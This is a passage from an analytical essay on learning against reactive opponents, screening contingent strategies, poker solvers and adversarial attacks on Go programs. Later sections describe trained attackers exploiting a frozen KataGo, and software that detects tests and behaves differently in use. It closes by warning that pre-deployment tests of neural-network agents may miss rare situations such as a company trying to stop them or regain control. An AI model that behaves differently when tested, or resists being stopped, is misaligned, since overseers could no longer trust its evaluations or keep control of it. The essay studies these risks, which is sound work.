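In the method behind these figures, the company shows all the remaining advertisements equally often in each batch except the last, and at each review it drops any that are clearly worse. In the last batch it shows only the one with the best results so far. The number of batches needed to come close to continuous learning grows as $\log\log T$, so going from a million visitors to a billion adds less than one batch. Keeping regret near the best possible level when one option is better by a fixed margin takes more batches, on the order of $\log T$.

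The timing of the reviews matters a lot. With two reviews, the first should come after about 2,700 visitors and the second after about 139,000. If they were evenly spaced, the first would come after 333,000 visitors, and the company could lose an amount of that order before learning anything. Choosing the review dates as results come in, instead of fixing them beforehand, makes little further difference.

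Parallel screening can work in the same way. Someone can generate and score plans for the first stage, carry out the best one, and then use the results to generate and score new plans. Premise 2 can therefore be true while premise 3 is too strong. A plan fixed for the whole task may do badly, but a few well-timed rounds of screening can recover much of the loss without a review before each move.

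This works for advertisements because what the company learns from early visitors remains true of later ones. *Regret Bounds for Batched Bandits* (Esfandiari, Karbasi and colleagues, 2019) also covers rewards that can follow any sequence, so that the better option may change at any time. With $B$ batches, the worst-case regret is at least of order $T/B$, because the rewards may change just after a review and the company will not find out until the next one. Matching continuous learning takes at least about $\sqrt{T/K}$ batches, where $K$ is the number of options. For two advertisements and a million visitors, that is at least about 700 batches instead of five.

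Even these rewards do not depend on what the company does, just as the length of job A does not depend on what you plan to do afterwards. But in a lawsuit, an opponent who knows when the company reviews its strategy can wait until the day after a review to send a new expert report.

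## Opponents who react, and why past data cannot score a proposal

The other side in the lawsuit is a reactive opponent if it chooses when to send its expert report based on the company's review dates, because its behaviour then depends on what the company did earlier. An oblivious opponent would send the report on the same day whatever the company did.

Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, state the difference in symbols. Let $x_t$ be the player's move in round $t$, and let $f_t(x_1,\dots,x_t)$ be the player's loss in that round, on a scale from 0 to 1. The opponent is oblivious if only the current move affects this loss, so that for any two histories

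$$f_t(x_1,\dots,x_{t-1},x_t)=f_t(x'_1,\dots,x'_{t-1},x_t).$$

A reactive opponent can choose all the functions $f_t$ before the first round, in which case it is following a contingent strategy.

The same environment can be oblivious to one player and reactive to another. *Online Learning with Switching Costs and Other Adaptive Adversaries* (Cesa-Bianchi, Dekel and Shamir, 2013) gives the example of a small investor whose trades have no measurable effect on the stock market. A fund whose orders move prices faces a reactive market, which is one reason backtests of trading rules can mislead.

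### Ordinary regret and policy regret

Regret compares a player's results with those of the best fixed choice. Write $X_t$ for the player's actual move, which may be random. Ordinary regret over $T$ rounds is

$$\max_y\;\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} f_t(X_1,\dots,X_t)-\sum_{t=1}^{T} f_t(X_1,\dots,X_{t-1},y)\right].$$

The second sum is the loss from playing $y$ in every round while the opponent keeps reacting to the moves actually played. Arora, Dekel and Tewari liken this to playing $y$ secretly. The secrecy makes no difference if the opponent is oblivious, but if the opponent is reactive, the sum describes something that could never happen.

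*Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* (Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues, 2026) shows how badly this can mislead in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each earns 0.6 if both cooperate and 0.2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 1 and the other earns nothing.

Suppose your opponent plays tit-for-tat, cooperating at first and then copying your previous move. If you cooperate for 100 rounds, you earn 60. Ordinary regret compares this with defecting 100 times against someone who keeps cooperating, which would earn 100, so your regret is 40. But against tit-for-tat, constant defection would earn 1 in the first round and 0.2 in each of the other 99, or 20.8 in total. A learner that keeps its ordinary regret low has to defect in nearly every round, so it earns about 0.2 per round instead of 0.6.

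Policy regret corrects the comparison:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} f_t(X_1,\dots,X_t)\right]-\min_{y}\sum_{t=1}^{T} f_t(y,\dots,y).$$

Policy regret is your expected loss minus what you would have expected to lose by playing the best single move in every round, with the opponent reacting to that move. Someone who always cooperates with a tit-for-tat player has no policy regret, because always defecting would have led to a larger loss.

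A player can even keep ordinary regret low by provoking the opponent. Suppose one move always leads the opponent to inflict the maximum loss in the next round, whatever the player does then. A player who keeps repeating that move will have almost no ordinary regret, because every alternative looks equally bad. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues warn that several well-known guarantees against "adaptive" adversaries use ordinary regret and so give little information about how well a player does against a reactive opponent.

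The two measures sometimes agree. In *Policy Regret in Repeated Games*, Arora and colleagues show that low ordinary regret implies low policy regret when both players use stable learning algorithms and policy regret counts only reactions to the last few moves. An algorithm is stable if changing the last few moves barely changes what it does next. Tit-for-tat is not stable, because its next move depends entirely on its opponent's last one.

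### One move punished for ever

Arora, Dekel and Tewari prove that no learner can guarantee low policy regret against every reactive opponent. Any learner has to choose its first move before it has seen how the opponent behaves. Let $y$ be a move that the learner chooses first with some probability $p > 0$, and consider an opponent who inflicts no loss in round one. In every later round, the loss is 1 if the learner's first move was $y$ and 0 otherwise.

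The learner's expected loss is $p(T-1)$. Any other move, played throughout, would have lost nothing, so policy regret is at least $p(T-1)$ and grows in proportion to the number of rounds. If there are two possible moves, the learner plays one of them first with probability at least one-half. Over 1,000 rounds, an opponent who punishes that move causes a policy regret of at least 499.5. The learner's ordinary regret is zero, because from round two onwards the loss is the same whichever move it plays.

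The opponent doesn't need to know the learner's algorithm. If it tosses a coin to decide which of the two moves to punish, every learner has an even chance of making the wrong one. For example, the company might open with a firm letter or a friendly one, without knowing which would make the other side refuse all further talks.

An opponent who does know the algorithm can exploit it in other ways. Exp3, a standard algorithm for bandit problems, gives each option a probability of being chosen and lowers it when the option does badly. Arora, Dekel and Tewari describe an opponent who copies these calculations and sets each option's loss equal to its current probability. Exp3 then drifts towards choosing all options equally often and keeps losing at a steady rate. If a player stuck to any one option instead, their average loss per round would shrink towards zero.

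### Holding each choice for a block

The impossibility proof relies on an opponent with unlimited memory. Arora, Dekel and Tewari show that if the loss in each round depends only on the current move and the $m$ moves before it, a learner can keep policy regret low by repeating each choice for a block of more than $m$ rounds and reviewing the results only between blocks.

A hypothetical shop can charge a high or a low price, and its rival charges whatever the shop charged three weeks earlier. The shop earns $10,000 a week if both prices are high and $7,000 if both are low. It earns $12,000 if only its own price is low and $6,000 if only the rival's is. After a long period of high prices, a three-week trial of the low price would suggest that the low price earns the shop an extra $2,000 a week.

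In a ten-week block, the low price earns $12,000 a week for three weeks and $7,000 a week for seven, an average of $8,500. When the shop goes back to the high price for ten weeks, it earns $6,000 a week for three weeks and $10,000 a week for seven, an average of $8,800. The longer trials rank the prices correctly, although the rival's delayed reactions distort both averages. A shop that knows about the delay can find the long-run figures by ignoring the first three weeks of each block.

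In the general method, an ordinary bandit algorithm chooses one move per block and learns only the block's average loss. With blocks of $\tau$ rounds, there are $T/\tau$ blocks. The algorithm's own regret over that many choices is of order $\sqrt{T/\tau}$, and each choice lasts $\tau$ rounds, so learning costs about

$$\tau\sqrt{T/\tau}=\sqrt{T\tau}.$$

The distorted rounds at the start of each block add at most $Tm/\tau$ to the regret. For a fixed $m$, the two sources of regret balance when $\tau$ is of order $T^{1/3}$, which gives policy regret of order $T^{2/3}$. For a million rounds, ignoring constants, the blocks are 100 rounds long and the regret is 10,000, compared with 1,000 against an oblivious opponent.

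*Bandits with Switching Costs* (2013) proves that no method can do much better, even against an opponent who only adds a fixed loss whenever the player changes moves. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with two options whose losses rise and fall together, one always slightly below the other. In a game of a million rounds, the difference might be 0.01. A player who stays with one option sees only the shared rise and fall, and can't learn which option is better. Finding out takes on the order of 10,000 switches, and the penalties for switching add up to about as much as the extra loss from choosing the worse option in every round.

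Gan (2026), in *Optimal Bandits with Switching Costs*, shows that the exact rate for this problem is $(T/\log T)^{2/3}$ for a fixed number of options. Holding one move throughout each block is therefore not quite optimal. Gan's method makes a few switches at random times within each block and gives more weight to results close to a switch.

Policy regret also depends on what the player learns after each round. The table shows the best achievable worst-case policy regret over a million rounds, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors. It combines the impossibility theorem with results reported by Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues and by Dekel and colleagues.

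| Opponent | Player sees only the result of its own move | Player also sees what other moves would have earned that round | Player sees the result for every possible history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oblivious | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Oblivious, but each change of move has a fixed cost | 10,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Reacts to a fixed number of recent moves, at least two | 10,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Reacts to the whole history | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |

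The last column is for counterfactual feedback, which means knowing how the opponent would have reacted to other histories. This feedback cuts regret by a factor of ten when the opponent has a limited memory, but it is useless when the opponent never forgets, because it arrives after the first move.

An opponent with a short memory can still produce lasting effects if it uses its own moves to carry information forward. Liu and colleagues construct an opponent whose second move depends on your first and who then repeats that move in every later round. It needs to remember only one round, yet your first move affects every later one, and policy regret again grows in proportion to $T$. The block method doesn't cover this case, because it requires the player's old moves to stop mattering after $m$ rounds. *Learning Safely Without Knowing the World* (2026) avoids the impossibility differently,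 by allowing the opponent unlimited memory but limiting the total strength of its reactions.

### Games with hidden information

The block method works when the player has few moves to choose from. Nguyen-Tang and Arora (2024), in *Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries*, consider a harder problem in which each round is a whole game, called an episode, and the player chooses a policy for it. A game with 10 steps, 10 possible situations and two actions has $2^{100}$ policies that specify an action for every situation at every step. Nguyen-Tang and Arora prove that learning can be infeasible even if the opponent has a short memory and never changes how it reacts. It becomes feasible if the opponent also responds similarly to similar policies.

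Arora (2026), in *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games*, extends the theory to games in which each side sees only part of the situation. The method works in stages called epochs:

1. Fit models of the game and of the opponent's reactions to all the data so far, and keep every model that fits nearly as well as the best one.
2. Choose the policy with the highest predicted value under any of these models.
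3. Play that policy for $m-1$ episodes and discard the results, so that the opponent's behaviour has time to settle.
4. Play it for up to $2^e$ more episodes, where $e$ is the number of the epoch, but stop early if the results contradict the model that led to the choice.

Policy regret then grows as $\sqrt{T}$, and Arora proves that no method can improve on this rate. Early stopping is necessary because a badly chosen policy could otherwise run for a number of episodes proportional to $T$. In a million episodes, at most about 20 epochs run to full length, though there can be many more that stop early. The method also works if the opponent's memory fades gradually. If the weight on past policies falls by 10 percent per episode, the player must discard about 145 episodes after each change of policy.

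This rate is better than $T^{2/3}$ because the assumptions are stronger. They are that the opponent reacts according to a fixed rule, that its reactions vary smoothly with the player's policy, and that the player's observations reveal enough about the hidden situation. Data from early epochs therefore remain useful. Choosing the policy in step 2 is computationally intractable in general, so the result describes how much data a learner needs but doesn't provide a practical method for large games.

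### Scoring untried proposals from records

All these methods let you try a choice and watch how the opponent responds. If you have only records of past play, you can't observe how the opponent would respond to a choice that hasn't been tried.

*Off-Policy Evaluation with Strategic Agents via Local Disclosure* (2026) studies how to estimate the value of a new decision rule from records made under an old one, when people change their behaviour in response to the rule. For example, a lender considering a new rule for approving loans can use its records to estimate how borrowers with given characteristics repay, provided that nothing unrecorded affects both those characteristics and repayment. It can also work out which applicants the new rule would approve. But applicants may change their finances to meet the new criteria, and the lender has to predict how.

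Records of contests have to cover even more. When a decision-maker has no opponent, the records in principle need to cover only the situations that the best policy would reach. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Offline Zero-Sum Markov Games* (2022) explains that this is not enough when two players have opposed interests and the aim is to find an equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by departing alone. *When is Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Game Solvable?* (2022) gives a stronger condition, that the records also cover what happens when either player departs from the equilibrium while the other sticks to it.

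Past data cannot score a proposal because two different games can fit the same records, as *Offline Equilibrium Finding* (2022) shows with a pair of examples. Suppose that in every case in the company's files, the other side answered a low opening offer with a modest counter-offer. The files don't show whether going straight to trial would have served the other side better, because nobody tried it. More files of the same kind would not help a scorer decide how risky a low offer is.

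When the scores come from past records alone, these results support premise 3, that independent proposals scored in advance cannot deliver the required performance. A good model of how the opponent reacts, perhaps a simulator, can provide the information that the records lack.

### Persistent agents face the same limit

The impossibility theorem applies to every learner, including an agent that remembers everything and reconsiders its plan after each round. It therefore doesn't support premise 4, that only an agent that stays in the task can adapt. If the company's opening letter ends the talks for good, an agent that stays in the task will find out in round two, too late to do anything about it. Someone who chose the letter by screening 100 drafts is in the same position. A good model of the other side would have helped either of them, but only before they sent the letter.

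The block method is closer to staged review than to continuous adaptation, since nothing changes during a block and each review could be a fresh round of screening. The reviews may have to be frequent, since a million rounds in blocks of 100 require about 10,000. They can be much rarer if the payoffs are stable. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues show that if each option's losses are independent draws from a fixed distribution and switching options carries a penalty, a player can get regret close to $\sqrt{T}$ with only about $\log\log T$ switches, much as in batched learning with random payoffs.

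Staged review of this kind needs many repetitions, so a company with a single lawsuit cannot use it. An insurer that faces the same law firm in hundreds of cases can try one approach for a block of cases and then compare it with another.

Low policy regret is also compatible with poor play if the menu contains only fixed moves. In the ten-round task, a player who repeats one counter can have no policy regret and still get only a third as many rounds right, on average, as one who waits for each reply. Staged review can close this gap if the menu includes contingent strategies, such as the waiting player's three-entry rule, because the player can hold that rule fixed for a whole block and still respond to every move.

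## Screening complete strategies instead of single proposals

The waiting player's three-entry rule is a contingent strategy, a complete rule for what to do after every possible history. Only 27 rules assign one of the three counters to each of the three replies. Simulating one ten-round game is usually enough to identify the rule that is always right, but scoring all 59,049 fixed lists doesn't identify a list that is always right.

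Premise 3 is about proposals, but people can instead screen contingent strategies, which specify how to respond to different events. They can generate 1,000 strategies, score each one before the first move and use the best. The scores then also reflect how well each strategy adapts.

### Von Neumann and Morgenstern's reduction

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern made this idea part of the foundation of game theory in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944). They defined a strategy as a plan that specifies a player's choice in every situation that could arise, given what the player would know at that point. Two players who have each written such a plan can give their plans to a referee, who can play out the game and announce the result in their absence.

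A long game of moves and replies, such as the lawsuit, therefore reduces to something like a sealed-bid auction, in which each player makes one choice without seeing the other's. If your strategies are the rows of a table and your opponent's are the columns, each cell contains the expected payoff for that pair of strategies.

The difficulty is the number of rows. Suppose the company opens the talks with a low or a high offer, the other side's reply is friendly, neutral or hostile, and the company then holds firm or concedes. A strategy that opens low needs an instruction for each of three replies, so there are $2^3=8$ of them. One is "open low, concede after a hostile reply, and otherwise hold firm". Another eight open high, which makes 16. (The full definition also requires instructions for what to do after the opening that the strategy doesn't use. This raises the number to 128, but the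 extra instructions never take effect.)

If the talks continue in the same way, with three possible replies after each of the company's moves and two options each time, the numbers grow as follows:

| Company's moves | Fixed lists of moves | Contingent strategies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 16 |
| 3 | 8 | 8,192 |
| 4 | 16 | About 1.1 trillion |
| 5 | 32 | About $2.7\times10^{36}$ |

This growth made the earliest method of solving poker games by computer, which listed every strategy, impractical. *Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved* (Bowling, Burch and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of Leduc hold'em, a small research game with six cards and two rounds of betting, which has only 288 distinguishable decision points but more than $10^{86}$ strategies. Later methods avoid the list by working on each decision point separately, so the amount of computation grows with the size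 of the game tree instead of the number of strategies. Someone without such a method can still screen a short list of candidate strategies, but the list may contain no good ones.

### Scoring many strategies on the same trees

An obvious way to score 1,000 strategies is to play each of them many times against a simulated opponent. Runs of one strategy are little help in judging another, because the two soon make different moves and receive different replies. Kearns, Mansour and Ng (1999), in *Approximate Planning in Large POMDPs via Reusable Trajectories*, found a way to score every strategy on the same simulated data. Their trajectory tree method works like this:

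1. Start from the opening situation. For each move available there, ask the simulator for one random outcome, including the reply and any payoff.
2. Do the same from each of the resulting situations, and continue until the last decision. The result is a tree with one branch for every sequence of moves.
3. Build more trees in the same way, independently of one another.
4. Run each candidate strategy through every tree. At each point, give it the history it would have observed, and follow the branch for the move it selects.
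5. Average each strategy's payoff over all the trees, and choose the strategy with the highest average.

A tree contains replies to moves that a given strategy would never make. Ordinary business records lack this counterfactual feedback. For any single strategy, the path through a random tree has the same probabilities as a fresh run against the simulator, so the strategy's average result across trees is a fair estimate of how it would perform against the simulator.

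The simulator may use information that the strategy will not have. Kearns and colleagues describe a simulated lift system that tracks how long every passenger has waited, although the real controller will receive only the call-button presses. Similarly, a simulated opponent in the lawsuit can have a secret minimum that it would accept, although the strategy has to work from the offers and replies.

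How many trees does this take? Suppose payoffs lie between 0 and 1. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far an average can stray from the true mean, the chance that $m$ trees misjudge one strategy by more than $\varepsilon$ is at most $2e^{-2m\varepsilon^2}$. With $n$ strategies, the chance of misjudging any of them is at most $n$ times as large. To keep that below $\delta$, it is enough to have

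$$m\geq\frac{\ln(2n/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}.$$

About 2,100 trees are enough to score all of 1,000 strategies to within 0.05 with 95 percent confidence, and about 3,500 are enough for a million. The top-scoring strategy is then within 0.10 of the best candidate, because its score may be 0.05 too high and the best candidate's 0.05 too low.

The trees themselves can be very large. With three possible moves at each of ten decisions, a full tree has 59,049 leaves and takes 88,572 calls to the simulator, while a single run takes ten. The approximate totals are:

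| Candidates | Trees, or runs per strategy | Calls with full trees | Calls with separate runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2,100 | 190 million | 21 million |
| 1,000,000 | 3,500 | 310 million | 35 billion |

Full trees therefore take more calls than separate runs for 1,000 strategies, but less than a hundredth as many for a million. Kearns and colleagues also suggest growing a branch only when a candidate strategy needs it. This never takes more calls than separate runs, and usually takes fewer, because many strategies share their early moves.

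The formula depends on the number of candidates, not their complexity. It applies to both 1,000 large neural networks and 1,000 short rules, as long as people fix the list before they generate the trees. If they adjust a network until it does well on a set of trees, its score on those trees will be too high, and they need new trees to test it. Kearns and colleagues give guarantees for searching an unlimited class of strategies, but the number of trees needed then grows with the flexibility of the class. For simple rules that compare a weighted sum of observations with a threshold, flexibility equals the number of weights. A similar guarantee for every setting of a network with billions of weights would require an impractical number of trees.

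They also describe a version that needs only records of play that was random from the start. With three possible moves at each of ten decisions, a random run matches a given strategy throughout once in 59,049 times, so getting 2,100 matching runs would take about 125 million random ones. That may be possible in a simulator, but no company would choose its moves at random in real lawsuits.

### When choosing the best strategy is tractable

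*When is Agnostic Reinforcement Learning Statistically Tractable?* (Jia, Li and colleagues, 2023) shows that whether a cleverer method can avoid needing exponentially many samples for long contests depends on which strategies are on the list. Its measure, spanning capacity, is the largest number of situation-move pairs that the strategies on the list can reach at any one step, in any environment without chance. If spanning capacity is small, a tester with a simulator can find a nearly best strategy using a manageable number of samples.

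For example, suppose every candidate strategy follows a default move except in one situation, and the candidates differ in which situation that is. Even if there are millions of candidates, each departs from the default at most once over ten two-way decisions, so only 11 sequences of moves can occur instead of 1,024. Similarly, a company can screen variations on a standard negotiating plan much more easily than it can screen plans of any kind.

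Some problems stay hard even with an excellent simulator. *The Role of Environment Access in Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (Krishnamurthy, Li and Sekhari, 2025) constructs a kind of combination lock in which only one sequence of two-way choices leads to the full reward. Each underlying situation can appear in an enormous number of forms, so a learner almost never sees the same form twice and cannot tell whether it is still on the right path. The paper proves that the number of samples must grow exponentially with the number of decisions, even if the learner can ask the simulator about any situation and move.

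The same paper has a more encouraging result for cases where the many forms conceal only a few underlying situations. The learner also needs to be able to return the simulation to any point it has already visited and to start it from a well-chosen spread of situations. The second ability is not enough without the first. With both, the number of samples grows only polynomially with the number of decisions and underlying situations, and only logarithmically with the number of strategies. The method builds a small model that gives approximately the right score to every strategy on the list.

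Simulated settlement talks might fit this description. Every letter is worded differently, but perhaps only a few things matter, such as whether the other side is bluffing, short of money or determined to go to trial. Software can also save a simulated negotiation and restart it from the middle. The theorem does not show whether a few hidden situations explain how litigants behave, which is an empirical question.

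It also helps to estimate how much reward will follow from each situation. Methods that do this can succeed in some cases where methods that only compare strategies provably cannot, though they need a suitable set of formulas for the estimates (Li, 2025, *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning*).

The problem is much easier when the situations are few enough to list. In *A View of the Certainty-Equivalence Method for PAC RL as an Application*, Kalyanakrishnan, Shah and Guguloth (2025) study the common method of sampling every move in every situation, estimating the odds of what follows, and choosing the best strategy for the resulting model. They show that this method amounts to averaging over a very large number of overlapping trajectory trees, which the learner never has to build. The number of samples grows polynomially with the number of situations, moves and decisions. In *Is Long Horizon Reinforcement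 Learning More Difficult Than Short Horizon Reinforcement Learning?*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2020) had already shown that when there are few situations, the number of practice games can grow as slowly as a power of the logarithm of the game's length.

Without a simulator, even scoring one strategy requires strong assumptions. *Trajectory Data Suffices for Statistically Efficient Policy Evaluation in Fixed-Horizon Offline RL* (Tkachuk, Szepesvári and Tan, 2026) gives a method that uses only complete records of past play. The records must cover every pairing of situation and move nearly as well as records of play under any strategy would, and for every strategy, a linear formula must correctly predict the rewards that follow. Even then, the number of records in the guarantee grows with the seventh power of the number of decisions, so the guarantee requires about 128 times as many records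 for a contest twice as long.

### Safety against every opponent

One kind of game has strategies that need no prediction of the opponent. In a two-player zero-sum game, whatever one player wins the other loses. Write $u(\sigma,\tau)$ for your expected payoff when you use strategy $\sigma$ and your opponent uses $\tau$, where both may include random choices. Von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 states that in a finite game

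$$\max_{\sigma}\min_{\tau}u(\sigma,\tau)=\min_{\tau}\max_{\sigma}u(\sigma,\tau)=v.$$

The number $v$ is the value of the game. An equilibrium strategy earns at least $v$ on average against every opponent, including one who has read the strategy and chosen the best response. This also holds against reactive opponents, because the strategies $\tau$ include every way of reacting.

Exploitability measures how far a strategy falls short of this guarantee:

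$$\text{exploitability}(\sigma)=v-\min_{\tau}u(\sigma,\tau).$$

In rock-paper-scissors, with 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, the game's value is 0. A player who chooses rock half the time and each of the others a quarter of the time loses 0.25 per round on average to an opponent who always chooses paper, so the player's strategy has an exploitability of 0.25. Choosing each option a third of the time has an exploitability of zero.

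This does not contradict the theorem that no learner can guarantee low policy regret against every reactive opponent. Policy regret compares your results with what the best fixed choice would have earned against the same opponent. An equilibrium strategy guarantees only the value of the game, so it protects you against strong opponents but can win less from weak ones than a strategy that exploits their mistakes. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, it breaks even on average against someone who always chooses rock, while a player who notices the habit can win every round by choosing paper.

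### Poker strategies fixed in advance

In 2015, Bowling and colleagues first published a nearly exact equilibrium strategy for heads-up limit hold'em, a two-player form of poker with fixed bet sizes. The game has about 319 trillion decision points, or 13.8 trillion after combining those that differ only by symmetry.

The CFR+ algorithm plays the game against itself repeatedly. At each decision point, it keeps a running total of how much better each move would have done than the strategy it was using, and it chooses moves with higher totals more often. Its average strategy over all the repetitions approaches an equilibrium. The calculation ran on 4,800 processors for 68 days.

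The finished strategy had an exploitability of just under one-thousandth of a big blind (the basic unit of stakes) per hand. With a $10 big blind, a perfect opponent would gain about one cent per hand on average. Bowling and colleagues imagine such an opponent playing 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, for 70 years. After these 61 million hands, the strategy would still have about a one-in-20 chance of being ahead.

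This is good evidence against premises 3 and 4. The program looks up what to do based on its own cards, the shared cards and the betting in the current hand. It does not learn about its opponent or remember earlier hands. People fixed all its responses in advance and could calculate how much it would lose to the worst possible opponent.

The CFR+ result is weaker evidence that parallel screening can find such strategies. CFR+ produced its strategy through self-play, in which each repetition improved on earlier ones, and the advance check then confirmed the strategy's quality. It did not generate many independent strategies and pick the best. The resulting strategy is probably far better than anything a search through random candidates would have found.

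Fixing every response in advance became impractical in larger poker games. In no-limit hold'em, players choose how much to bet, and the two-player version researchers used as a standard test has about $10^{161}$ decision points. Claudico, a program from Carnegie Mellon University, lost to professionals in 2015 by 91 thousandths of a big blind per hand. Its successor Libratus played 120,000 hands against four leading professionals in 2017 and won by 147 thousandths per hand.

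Libratus started with a strategy that its developers had computed in advance for a simplified game. Later in each hand, it calculated a more detailed strategy for the situation it had reached. Between days of play, it worked out better responses to bet sizes that its opponents had often used and the original strategy did not cover. The search during a hand is still a fixed procedure that people could test beforehand, but nobody could list all its responses or calculate its exact exploitability. The overnight changes are closer to staged review because they used earlier play in the match.

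### More players and shared interests

A lawsuit is not zero-sum, because both sides save money if they avoid a trial. In such games, an equilibrium strategy loses the guarantee it has in zero-sum games. Suppose two people each get what they demand if their demands total no more than $100,000, and otherwise get nothing. Demands of $60,000 and $40,000 are in equilibrium, and so are two demands of $50,000. If you play the first equilibrium and demand $60,000, while the other person plays the second and demands $50,000, you both get nothing.

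You could still choose the strategy with the best worst case, but that may be a poor aim. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, that strategy is constant defection, which guarantees only a third of what each player earns when both cooperate.

In games with three or more players, the others can combine against one player even if the total payoff is fixed. No theorem guaranteed that Pluribus would be safe against every group of opponents, but in 2019 it beat leading professionals at six-player no-limit hold'em with a precomputed strategy and search during play.

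Where there is no such guarantee, people have to score strategies against particular opponents, and the choice of opponents can decide the winner. A famous example is the political scientist Robert Axelrod's 1980 computer tournament for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Specialists in game theory submitted 14 programs, and Axelrod added one that moved at random. Each program was a contingent strategy, fixed before the first match. Tit-for-tat, one of the shortest, had the highest average score, although it can never score more than its opponent in a single match.

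Axelrod then calculated that a more forgiving program, which defects only after its opponent defects twice in a row, would have won the tournament if anyone had entered it. Someone entered it in a second tournament, which attracted 62 entries from people who could read the results of the first. It finished 24th because some of the new programs exploited its leniency. Tit-for-tat won again. The tournaments show that a short, fixed rule can adapt well enough to beat much more elaborate ones, but a high score against one group of opponents may not carry over to the next.

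### Errors in the simulated opponent

Simulating more trees reduces the sampling error $\varepsilon$ but doesn't correct mistakes in the simulator. If the simulator's average payoff for any strategy may be wrong by as much as $\beta$, the chosen strategy is guaranteed to be within $2\varepsilon+2\beta$ of the best candidate.

Small errors can also accumulate. Suppose that, after any history, the simulated opponent's reply differs from the real one's 2 percent of the time. Over ten replies, the chance of at least one difference is $1-0.98^{10}$, or about 18 percent. If payoffs run from 0 to 1, a strategy's score could be wrong by up to 0.18, more than three times the sampling error allowed in the earlier calculation. The actual error may be much smaller, since many differences do not affect the outcome.

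Choosing the strategy with the highest simulated score favours strategies that benefit from the simulator's mistakes. If the simulated opponent gives in too easily to threats, for example, the winning strategy will probably make many threats. Testing the top-scoring strategies against several simulated opponents helps only to the extent that those opponents do not share the mistake.

### Opponents who study a frozen strategy

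A strategy can also fail against an opponent trained to beat it. KataGo, a program for the game Go, plays far better than any human under normal conditions. Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a second program to beat a frozen copy of KataGo in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022). The attacking program learned from its games against KataGo and used KataGo's own neural network to predict KataGo's replies.

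The attacker won more than 97 percent of games against a version of KataGo that examined 4,096 positions per move, more than KataGo needs to beat the best human players. When KataGo examined 10 million positions per move, the attacker still won 72 percent of 50 games. Training the attacker took about 14 percent of the computing power used to train KataGo.

Amateurs can beat the attacker, but it defeats KataGo by getting it to form a large ring of connected stones, then surrounding and capturing the ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99 percent until shortly before the capture. One member of the research team, a Go expert, learned the method from game records and used it without computer help to win over 90 percent of games against a highly ranked KataGo program on a public server.

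KataGo's developers added positions from these attacks to its training, and the original attacker then almost always lost. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested whether this and two other defences would hold up against newly trained attackers:

| Defence | Positions examined per move by the defender | New attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Training on attack positions, December 2023 version | 512 | 91% |
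| The same version, against a different attacker | 4,096 | 65% |
| Further training on attack positions, May 2024 version | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training against successive attackers | 512 | 81% |
| A different type of neural network, the vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences did make attacks harder. The attacker that had won 81 percent of games after the nine rounds of training won only 4 percent when the defender examined 4,096 positions per move. However, another attacker won 42 percent at 65,536 positions per move. Tseng and colleagues conclude that defending against any fixed attack takes few resources, but that none of these defences protects against new attacks.

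A strategy's good record against test opponents does not put an upper limit on how exploitable it is. If a strategy wins all of 1,000 test games, you can be 95 percent confident that it would lose fewer than about 0.3 percent of games against opponents drawn in the same way. That figure does not apply to an opponent who searches for its weaknesses. Bowling and colleagues could calculate the worst case for their poker strategy, but nobody can do this for Go, where a successful attack gives only a lower bound on exploitability.

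The attackers could run KataGo's network on any position and play a very large number of practice games, which an opponent in a lawsuit may not be able to do. When Wang and colleagues tried their program on two other Go systems that it had not trained against, it won only 6.1 percent of games against one and 3.5 percent against the other. A company can therefore reduce the danger by keeping its strategy secret, using it only a few times, or choosing at random among several good ones. Secrecy will not help much if the other side can buy the same model and repeat the screening.

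These results don't favour a persistent agent over a screened strategy either. KataGo searched again before every move and still lost. Any agent whose network stays fixed during use may have similar blind spots. Tseng and colleagues suggest updating the defending program as its opponents learn, but they did not test this. People who screen strategies can also replace a strategy between contests.

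### Strategies that behave differently under test

Scoring a strategy in advance assumes that it will behave in use as it did in the test. A lookup table that takes only the official history as input is certain to do so, because the same history always leads to the same move. A more complicated program may have other inputs, such as the date, the style of the messages or the speed of the replies. If these differ between the simulation and the real negotiation, the program can follow a different rule in use than it did in the test.

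Volkswagen deliberately programmed the engine software in some of its diesel cars to detect laboratory emissions tests, turn on the full pollution controls during them, and reduce the controls on the road. US regulators made the deception public in 2015. Anyone who tests software before approving it, including a regulator of trading algorithms, has to consider that it might also detect the test and behave differently in use.

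A network can behave differently in simulations than in real use without anyone intending it, because training can make it respond to a feature that was useful in simulations and is found only there. More realistic tests reduce this risk, but the testers have to guess which differences from real use affect the network's behavior.

### When the strategy is a neural network

A large AI agent with fixed parameters is a contingent strategy in von Neumann and Morgenstern's sense, because its history so far determines its next move, or the odds of each possible move. If the company's 1,000 candidates are neural networks that can conduct a negotiation, screening strategies means testing 1,000 agents and deploying one. This requires the same number of trees as screening 1,000 short rules, but it loses much of the original safety appeal, because the chosen network will read letters and make decisions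 for weeks.

The tests measure how well each network negotiates in typical runs but provide much less information about rare events. If a situation comes up once in 10,000 runs, about 2,100 simulated runs have an 81 percent chance of missing it. Even terrible behaviour in that situation would lower the network's average payoff by at most 0.0001 on a scale from 0 to 1. The rare situation might be the company trying to stop the negotiation or take back control.

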